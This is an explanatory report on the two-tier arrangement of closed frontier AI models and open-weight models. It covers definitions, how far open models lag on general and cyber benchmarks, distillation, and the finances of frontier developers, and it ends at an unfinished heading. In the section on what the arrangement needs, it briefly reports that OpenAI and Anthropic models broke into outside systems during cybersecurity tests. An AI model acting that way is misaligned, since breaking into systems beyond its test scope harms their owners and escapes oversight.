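# Whether frontier AI should stay with private companies while open models spread

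## The question and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and sell access to them as a service. Other models are open, meaning that anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. The best open models are months behind the best commercial ones. The federal government wants to lead in both. *美国AI“开源”转向，背后是一场应对中国崛起的“双轨竞争”* (Sun, 2026), a Chinese commentary on American strategy, traces this policy to the AI Action Plan of 2025. In that plan, the Trump administration argued that the global contest depends on who has the largest ecosystem of developers and users as well as who has the most advanced models, and that the country therefore needs leading open models of its own. Whether frontier AI should stay with private companies while open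 models spread is a question about money, safety and control. People on every side use the same few terms in different senses, so the terms need defining before the arguments.

### Weights and who has them

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is essentially a large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of these numbers until the model can predict text and then generate it. The weights hold much of what the model has learned, so anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without asking permission, train it further and change how it behaves. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on an ordinary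 hard drive, though running the model takes many specialised chips.

A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are the standard examples. Customers use them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Every request passes through computers that the developer or a partner controls, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut users off. OpenAI (2024), in a submission to the US Commerce Department, described working with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The company pointed out that hackers with their own copy of the weights would not have needed to use its systems.

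An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, set off the debate of 2026. Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* names Nvidia's Nemotron and Google's Gemma as American examples. Once the weights are released, the original developer permanently loses control of them. Even Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that companies signed in defense of such models, concedes this.

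A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods, so that outsiders can rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit in Seattle, has released its Olmo models this way. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, sets a stricter test in its Open Source AI Definition 1.0. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. The definition is more lenient about data than its reputation suggests, because a developer who cannot share some of the data may provide a full description instead.

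Kimi K3 fails this test on its licence alone. Willison noted that any company selling access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot calls the model "open weight", but the press was less precise. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) described the licence as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

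Frank thinks the distinction matters little in practice. He argues that most users want low cost and the freedom to customise, and that the weights alone give them both. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that organisations should be wary of models whose origins they cannot examine. Frank is probably right about everyday use, but a country that has the weights without the recipe can run today's model and still depends on the original developer for the next one.

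"Frontier" covers unreleased models too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra, a model family it had not yet released, with advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. Comparing the best open model with the best product on sale therefore understates how far ahead the leading companies are. Developers also use the word as advertising. Moonshot placed K3 among its "open frontier models" on the *Kimi-K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, though K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the company's own tests.

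Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which passes on part of the second model's ability at low cost. When DeepSeek (2025), a Chinese laboratory, released its R1 model, it also distilled R1 into six smaller ones, and it rated the two largest as equal to OpenAI's o1-mini. The dispute is over distilling another company's closed model, by sending it questions in bulk, rather than one's own. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency regards Chinese distillation as a form of intellectual property theft, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported. Distillation matters to this report's question because a follower who can distil the leader's model can close the gap without spending what the leader spent.

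In finance, a privately held company is one whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. In this report, the phrase means that private investors, not the state, own the company, so it includes publicly traded companies such as Google and Meta.

### The two-tier arrangement and its rivals

In the two-tier arrangement, private domestic companies develop the most capable models, pay for them with investors' money and customers' fees, and keep the weights to themselves. Open-weight models reach a similar level some months later, and anyone can then use them without the leading companies' permission. The closed tier earns the revenue, and its developers can still withdraw the newest abilities if they need to. Startups, universities and public bodies get cheap models they can adapt from the open tier. Sun calls this a dual-track strategy, in which closed flagship models remain the most capable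 while open weights compete for developers and technical standards. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) also argues that the United States needs both kinds.

One rival proposal is to open the frontier itself, making the strongest models downloadable too. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, came close to this in a post that The State of AI quoted: "The world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models." Calls to open the frontier sometimes propose less than that. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) endorses a statement from the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University. The statement calls for more investment and collaboration on open models, which is compatible with keeping two tiers. If the frontier were fully open, developers would need some other way to pay for it, since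 rivals could offer each new model as soon as its developer did.

Others would restrict open weights. Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both warned policymakers in 2026 about the risks of powerful open models. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a danger of regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. Fortune (2026) described a possible federal ban on Chinese open models and AI executives' opposition to it. Frank fears a licensing regime, or a ban above some level of capability. Few of the companies openly advocate an outright ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disavowed the idea and asked for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Testing could still restrict open models if they regularly failed it.

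The third alternative is a publicly owned frontier. One or more governments would pay for and own the most capable models, as they do with particle accelerators, and would decide what to release and when. Unsurprisingly, none of the five industry proposals that Axios mapped in July 2026 included public ownership.

### How the split arose

Nobody designed the split between private frontier models and open ones. In February 2019 OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model of 1.5 billion parameters that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI feared people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation, so it published only a much smaller version. It then released larger versions one at a time and looked for signs of abuse after each, a method it called staged release. In November it published the full weights, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse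 so far".

The closed, paid frontier began when OpenAI changed course with GPT-3. In June 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that it would offer its new models through a paid API instead of releasing them openly, and it gave both commercial and safety reasons. The first was that revenue would help pay for its research. It added that few organisations could afford to run models of that size, and that it could adjust access if some use turned out to be harmful.

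Meta, the owner of Facebook, took the opposite approach, though cautiously at first. In February 2023 it offered researchers a model in four sizes under a noncommercial licence, granting access case by case to those who applied (Meta, *Introducing LLaMA*, 2023). About a week later somebody posted the whole package on the message board 4chan. Users put copies on public sites and Meta filed takedown requests, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, free for commercial use (Meta, 2023).

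DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. DeepSeek rated it level with o1, an OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning. Soon afterwards Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). In August OpenAI began offering open models alongside its closed ones when it released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI rated the larger one close to o4-mini, a smaller model in its paid range, and presented the pair as a complement to its hosted products. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, observed that OpenAI had used only publicly known components, so the release gave away none of the techniques behind its best systems.

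Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model further narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. Within days, demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped taking new subscribers. But on 27 July it published the weights as promised, which let other firms host the model themselves.

Several public statements on AI policy appeared around the release of K3. On 14 July, before the release, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight to test models before release. K3 prompted the letter of 24 July in defence of open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies; OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.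 Amodei replied on 27 July. The next day, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that broad access guards against control by a handful of companies and governments. Also that day, 1,324 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

### What the arrangement needs

The two-tier arrangement lasts only while five things hold together, and some of them pull against each other.

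1. Private money has to keep coming. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that open models squeeze the leaders' profits and so their capacity to invest. If he is right, the open tier eats away at the tier it follows.

2. Open models have to come from sources the country can rely on. Sun cites research from Stanford University that found Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, ahead of Llama in downloads on Hugging Face by September 2025, and Chinese models underneath about 63 percent of that month's new modified versions. Supply of this kind can fail from either end. A Chinese developer may stop publishing, or Washington may forbid Americans to use what it publishes. Copies already downloaded would go on working, but they would age.

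3. The lag has to be long enough for safety and profit, and short enough to be useful. Developers need time to earn back what they spent, and defenders need time to prepare before a dangerous ability is in everyone's hands. Users of open models want the wait to be brief. No law of the technology guarantees that a lag satisfying all of them exists, and the lag that suits investors may differ from the one that suits a security agency.

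4. The leading developers have to stay at home. A government can tax, inspect or call on a company within its borders far more easily than one that has moved its research abroad. The signatories of the July letter warned that premature limits on open models would drive innovation overseas, and closed developers can make the same threat about rules aimed at them.

5. Someone has to be able to hold the developers to account. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The United States then had no detailed safety standards for such models. Shareholders can punish a company for losing money, but they have much less reason to punish it for a risk that falls on other people. That job needs a regulator, a court or an independent tester with access to the models, including those the company has not yet released.

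## How far open models trail the best closed models

Estimates of the lag for open models released in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. Both figures are estimates for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, so much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. The reliability of any policy or profit forecast based on the lag therefore depends on how well it was measured.

### Calculating a lag

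An open-weight model's lag is the number of days between the public release of its weights and the earlier release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from one test that rates every model on the same scale.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts old and new models on a common scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. The first closed model on sale to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier, on 1 September.

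No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a stronger open model. A lag measured on release day is therefore a low point, and the average over all days is higher.

### General ability

By Raschka's count, the best American open model on 3 December was about twice as far behind the best closed models as the best Chinese open model was. Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. For a government that wants American open models, the lag is therefore about six months, compared with about three if it accepts Chinese ones.

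The research group Epoch AI calculated the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It used its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into one score. For each day, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated both models' scores each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright.

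The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), estimated a larger gap. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models, roughly level with GPT-5. CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which examiners use to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

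CAISI fitted capability scores to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task.

The lag was shorter, at six months, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI found it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Z.ai itself had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8.

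### Cybersecurity

Hacking ability has had the closest attention, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models. The UK AI Security Institute's first estimate, published in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, was that open models trail by four to seven months. The two ends of the range come from two kinds of test.

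The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Some suit a data analyst with little security training, and others need an expert with ten years' experience. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into without help. The best known, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, and the institute estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. The institute trusts the short tasks more, since it has many of them and only a few networks. It also thinks its tests slightly understate what open models can do, because it did not tune the software around them.

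In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index and ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 first among open models. The British and Epoch figures don't establish a trend, because the tests differ and the best closed models had improved. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the British institute had seen. The institute had warned that its own result did not predict whether open models would make similar jumps.

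The UK and US government institutes tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published the weights, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it was significantly below the newest closed models. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases on average. In "The Last Ones", a multi-step attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes did not estimate the lag in months, and they called the results preliminary because K3's overall cyber score was based only on the browser test.

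A month later GLM-5.3 came much closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had been the first to do in April. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a test in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* points the same way. GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. Open models gained this one skill within four to five months of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 can still score below Mythos Preview overall, because a model can have an ability and still succeed less often than the leader.

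### Why the figures differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the best closed models range from about two to eight months, depending on the test. CAISI put it about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal tracking page, puts the lag at 2.2 months using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag was five months on the British institute's short hacking tasks and eight months on CAISI's full suite.

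CAISI's results by subject help to explain the spread. On problems from a public mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 92 and GPT-5.5 scored 100, all too close to the ceiling to show much of a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 60 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, the three models scored 46, 63 and 79 percent, respectively.

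Tuning models to public tests probably explains part of this, and Epoch AI suspects that makers of open models do it more aggressively. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Private tests also tend to be newer and harder, which may explain some of that difference. CAISI committed to its set of tests in advance, which rules out the suspicion that it picked tests on which a Chinese model would look bad.

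A model can also be ahead in one field and far behind in another. K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding comparison run by the evaluator Arena when it appeared, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Within the same week, it emerged that K3 had failed to complete a single browser attack. Many customers buy website code, so developers have good reason to train for it. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

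All of these figures measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale, so if its developer finished it three months earlier, a published lag of three months is really six. Raschka and Epoch AI both give this warning, and Mythos Preview shows how much the choice of starting date can matter. Anthropic at first gave that model only to selected defenders. It scored 80 percent on PortBench, while Opus 4.8, a closed model that anyone could buy, scored 61 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent.

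Models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that they matched the frontier within a year.

### What lengthens or shortens the lag

Computing capacity is the leaders' clearest advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72 percent of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. More capacity allows larger training runs and more experiments, and the US restricts chip exports to preserve the difference.

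Developers that follow the leader need much less computing power, however. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 arithmetic operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored only slightly higher on Epoch's index, is about eleven times as large. Epoch calls the GPT-5 estimate speculative, but even a large error would still mean that Moonshot used far less computing power. Neither figure includes the failed experiments that the leader also has to pay for.

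Chips also can't explain why American open models trail Chinese ones. Amazon has no shortage of computing capacity, yet Ergo was three months behind K3.1 Pro. The American companies with the strongest models keep them closed, while the Chinese companies with the strongest models have mostly published theirs. Ergo's six-month lag is therefore largely due to which companies choose to release weights.

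Published methods shorten the lag because followers don't have to discover them independently. Z.ai, for example, has outlined how it made GLM-5.3. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as stating that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the later stage in which developers train a text predictor to carry out tasks. Competitors now know that two months of post-training can improve a model a great deal. People who change employers also bring knowledge of methods, including unpublished ones. Their effect on the lag is hard to measure in months because a new employee's start date can't be matched to a benchmark score the way a model release can.

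*My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by training continually on feedback from their users. Developers of open models see little of this feedback, since most copies run on other people's machines.

The measured lag also depends on when companies release their models. Moonshot added eleven days to it by putting K3 on sale before publishing the weights. Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to work on safety, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). When closed companies keep a model in-house, the measured lag shrinks but their real lead does not.

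### How much of the catching up is distillation

DeepSeek's smaller R1 models leave little doubt that distillation works, but there is only weak evidence on how much Chinese developers have benefited from American models.

Most of the accusations come from American officials and companies. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but that conclusion does not quantify the share. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder argued that K3's poor hacking results lend the charge some support. The inference is reasonable, because a copied model should be strongest where the original answers freely, and closed developers block many requests for help with attacks. But K3 would show the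 same pattern of results if Moonshot had concentrated on coding and neglected attacks, or had tuned the model to public tests.

GLM-5.3's results are just as ambiguous. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert thinks the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work, and notes that its team released its first GLM model in March 2021. Z.ai says all the gains came from post-training, which fits that explanation but also fits distillation, since that is when a developer would train on another model's answers.

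Developers can distil only models they can query, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Z.ai nonetheless reached the same kind of hacking ability within five months, which casts some doubt on the idea that followers depend entirely on copying. However, Z.ai could still have learned from GPT-5.5 and other models on public sale.

Distillation probably contributes something to a follower's performance, but any percentage would be a guess. Measuring its share would require training the same model twice, with and without the borrowed outputs, and only the developer accused of distilling could do that. Anthropic and OpenAI can count suspicious queries in their own records, but they can't tell from the count how much the follower's model improved.

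### The record since 2023

Early open models were far behind the best closed ones. SemiAnalysis rescaled each period's tests so that the best result at the time counts as 100. In 2023, Llama 2 scored 39.9, while its OpenAI competitor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 75.7. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 reached 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, when the gap is measured in months, individual models' lags at release don't show the same steady improvement.

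| Open model | Weights published | Lag at release (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 2.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 9.8 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.3 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 2.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 3.4 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* |
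| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 5.7 | Raschka |

The two sources use different indexes from Artificial Analysis, so small differences between rows mean little. Larger differences are also hard to interpret, because a single strong release can change the gap sharply. The tracking page shows its widest gap in December 2024, while the analysis of 17 benchmarks found the smallest gap one month later, around the release of R1.

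The longer series also show different trends. The British institute's estimate of the lag on hacking fell from 6–10 months for models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag on general ability rose slightly, from an average of 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025 (as calculated at the time) to 4 months in early 2026.

Some people have extrapolated the trends anyway. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, which rates models by the length, in human working hours, of the tasks they can complete half the time. It found that open models were about 4.4 months behind, and that task length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Dborin's *Prediction*, a post for the AI company Doubleword, used a chart of the gap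 to forecast that a frontier open model would appear on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) expects the gap to widen instead, with Chinese models up to nine months behind under pressure from chip controls and action against distillation.

Past data supports a forecast that the best open model will stay between two and ten months behind the best closed one while the current developers keep releasing open models, but it doesn't show when open models will catch up. Of the 324 open models on the tracking page, only 23 set a new open record, and the recent record-setters came from a handful of companies, most of them Chinese. If those companies stopped releasing open models, the lag would grow by a day every day until Amazon or another developer released an open model better than K3.1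 Pro.

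## How private capital pays for frontier models

For a few months after a closed model goes on sale, no open model is as good, and the developer has to earn back much of the model's cost in that time. How many months it needs depends on what the model cost, what customers pay for it, and how far prices fall once an open model catches up. Dean Ball's argument that open models reduce how much the leading developers can invest depends on these figures. Outsiders used to guess at them, but Anthropic published detailed accounts in the autumn of 2026, and some of OpenAI's figures have leaked.

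### What a frontier developer spends

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $17.5 billion, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). About $9.9 billion, more than half of the spending, went on computing and infrastructure, based on the research firm Sacra's figure that revenue was 1.72 times that expense. Another $2 billion was a non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. That leaves about $5.6 billion for staff, sales and everything else. Roughly $1 billion of it was probably share-based pay, judging by the gap between Anthropic's operating loss and its adjusted profit, which excludes share-based pay and the donation charge.

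Some of the computing goes on training new models and the rest on running existing ones for customers. *Open vs. closed models*, by the asset manager Vontobel, cites a forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that running models would take about two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one-third in 2023.

Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 comes to about 6.4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, both illustrative figures, the run takes about 44 million chip-hours and costs about $110 million, roughly 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Later models probably needed far more computing than GPT-5. The final run is still likely to be a small part of the development cost, which also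 includes failed experiments, post-training and researchers' pay.

Chips and related equipment make up about 80 percent of the cost of a data centre, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic has so far left most of that cost to others by renting. In the first half of 2026, it spent only $482 million on capital equipment, while its operations generated $3.93 billion in cash. But by November it had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reported that $70 billion of this was due within twelve months, slightly more than Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. Tully found that the company can't cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion in contracts it had disclosed in October, so it owes about $441 billion regardless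 of customer demand.

Computing capacity costs more when bought at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such capacity in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company said this spending was the main reason it went from a profit of $974 million the quarter before to an operating loss of $567 million.

OpenAI loses much more. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. In its latest reported quarter, OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. The company expects to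 use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, 80 percent more than it forecast at the start of the year, and another $40 billion in 2027. Those forecasts come from Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site that draws on foreign press reports.

### Where the money comes from

The largest source of money for frontier models is the cash that big technology companies earn from their existing businesses. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). For the whole year, Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. These totals cover everything the companies build, so not all of the money goes to AI. Vontobel found that operating cash flow still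 covers most of the spending, although the plans for 2026 use up nearly all of that cash. Borrowing is growing mainly among newer companies.

Google and Meta can cover a loss on a model with advertising revenue. As long as shareholders tolerate such losses, neither company needs any single model to recover its cost before an open rival appears. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they raise money from outsiders in several ways.

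Some of those outside investors also supply the companies they invest in. Amazon, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, agreed in April 2026 to invest up to another $25 billion in it, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Google, the chipmaker Nvidia and five other technology companies took part in a $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares in November, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic surpasses SpaceX with record IPO of US$ 81.3 billion* (2026). Much of this money returns to the investors as payment for chips and computing. Payments to Microsoft, a large shareholder, made up close to half of OpenAI's 2025 costs.

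SpaceX, the rocket company, builds AI models and also sells computing capacity to a competitor, Anthropic, which has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, in what was then the largest offering on record. Tully described SpaceX's capital spending as mushrooming.

Private funding rounds have also grown very large. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at $965 billion. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates that by late October Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Some of the money came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares gain value, accounting rules require the company to record a loss on the notes,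 even though it pays out no cash. These charges made up $94 billion of the $104 billion that Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026. Its operating loss, a better measure of the business, was $1.26 billion over the same period.

Anthropic's public offering followed on 18 November. The company had planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but offered 980 million at $83, raising $81.31 billion, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That total excludes the $26 billion share sale to technology companies. Some of the $81.31 billion may have gone to existing shareholders, because Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), allowed them to sell shares in the same offering and keep the proceeds. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which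 valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

OpenAI was having more trouble raising money. It cut the target for its latest private round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had raised about $11 billion by 6 November. It is not close to running out of money, though. A person familiar with its finances said it had $130 billion on its balance sheet (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). At the forecast rate of spending, that would last about three years.

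### How long the lead has to last

A frontier model is expensive to develop but cheap to copy. Once an open model of similar quality exists, any company with enough chips can download it and sell access at little more than the cost of running it. These companies have no development costs to recover, so a closed developer that matches their price has almost nothing left to cover its own. The closed developer therefore needs some months of pricing power before the open model appears, when it can charge well above running costs without losing its customers.

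A simple model shows how many:

profit = mL + (1 − d)m(T − L) − F

F is the cost of developing the model, and m is the monthly margin, or what customers pay minus what it costs to serve them. T is the number of months the model stays on sale, and L is its lead over open rivals in months. When an open model catches up, the margin falls by a share d. The developer therefore earns m a month during the lead and (1 − d)m a month for the rest of the model's commercial life. It breaks even when

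L = (F − (1 − d)mT) / (dm)

A hypothetical model costs $5 billion to develop, sells for 12 months and earns a margin of $1 billion a month until an open rival appears. If the rival cuts the margin by 70 percent, to $0.3 billion a month, the developer needs a 2-month lead to break even. If the rival cuts it by 90 percent, the developer needs a lead of about 4.2 months.

| Illustrative case | Break-even lead if d = 0.7 (months) | Break-even lead if d = 0.9 (months) |
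|---|---|---|
| F = $5 billion, m = $1 billion, T = 12 months | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| Development costs $8 billion | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| The model sells for only 6 months | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| The margin is only $0.5 billion a month | 9.1 | 9.8 |

When d is 0.7, a 60 percent rise in development costs triples the lead the developer needs. Frontier costs have been rising quickly, so a lead long enough to recover the cost of one generation of models may be too short for the next. Higher revenue can offset this, and Anthropic's has grown much faster than 60 percent.

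The answer also depends heavily on d at the leads developers actually get. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 2.1 months behind at release on Raschka's measure. With a 2.1-month lead and the figures in the first row, a developer would make about $70 million if d were 0.7 and lose about $1.9 billion if d were 0.9.

Nobody outside the companies knows d, and it may change with the supply of chips. Vontobel put the price of leading open models at roughly one-tenth that of closed ones, which would suggest a large fall in price once open models catch up. But it also noted that any cloud company can offer the same open model only if it has spare chips to run it. Microsoft disclosed $80 billion of cloud orders that it could not fill for lack of power. While capacity is that scarce, customers bid against each other for chip time, and a free model does not lower the price much. A glut of chips would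 push d towards its upper end.

The formula leaves out closed competitors, who can take customers long before any open model does. It also assumes that an open model is an equivalent product once it matches a closed model's benchmark score. Companies that have built a closed model into their software take time to switch, so its developer may keep a commercial lead after an open model has matched its score.

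### Whether rivals discourage investment

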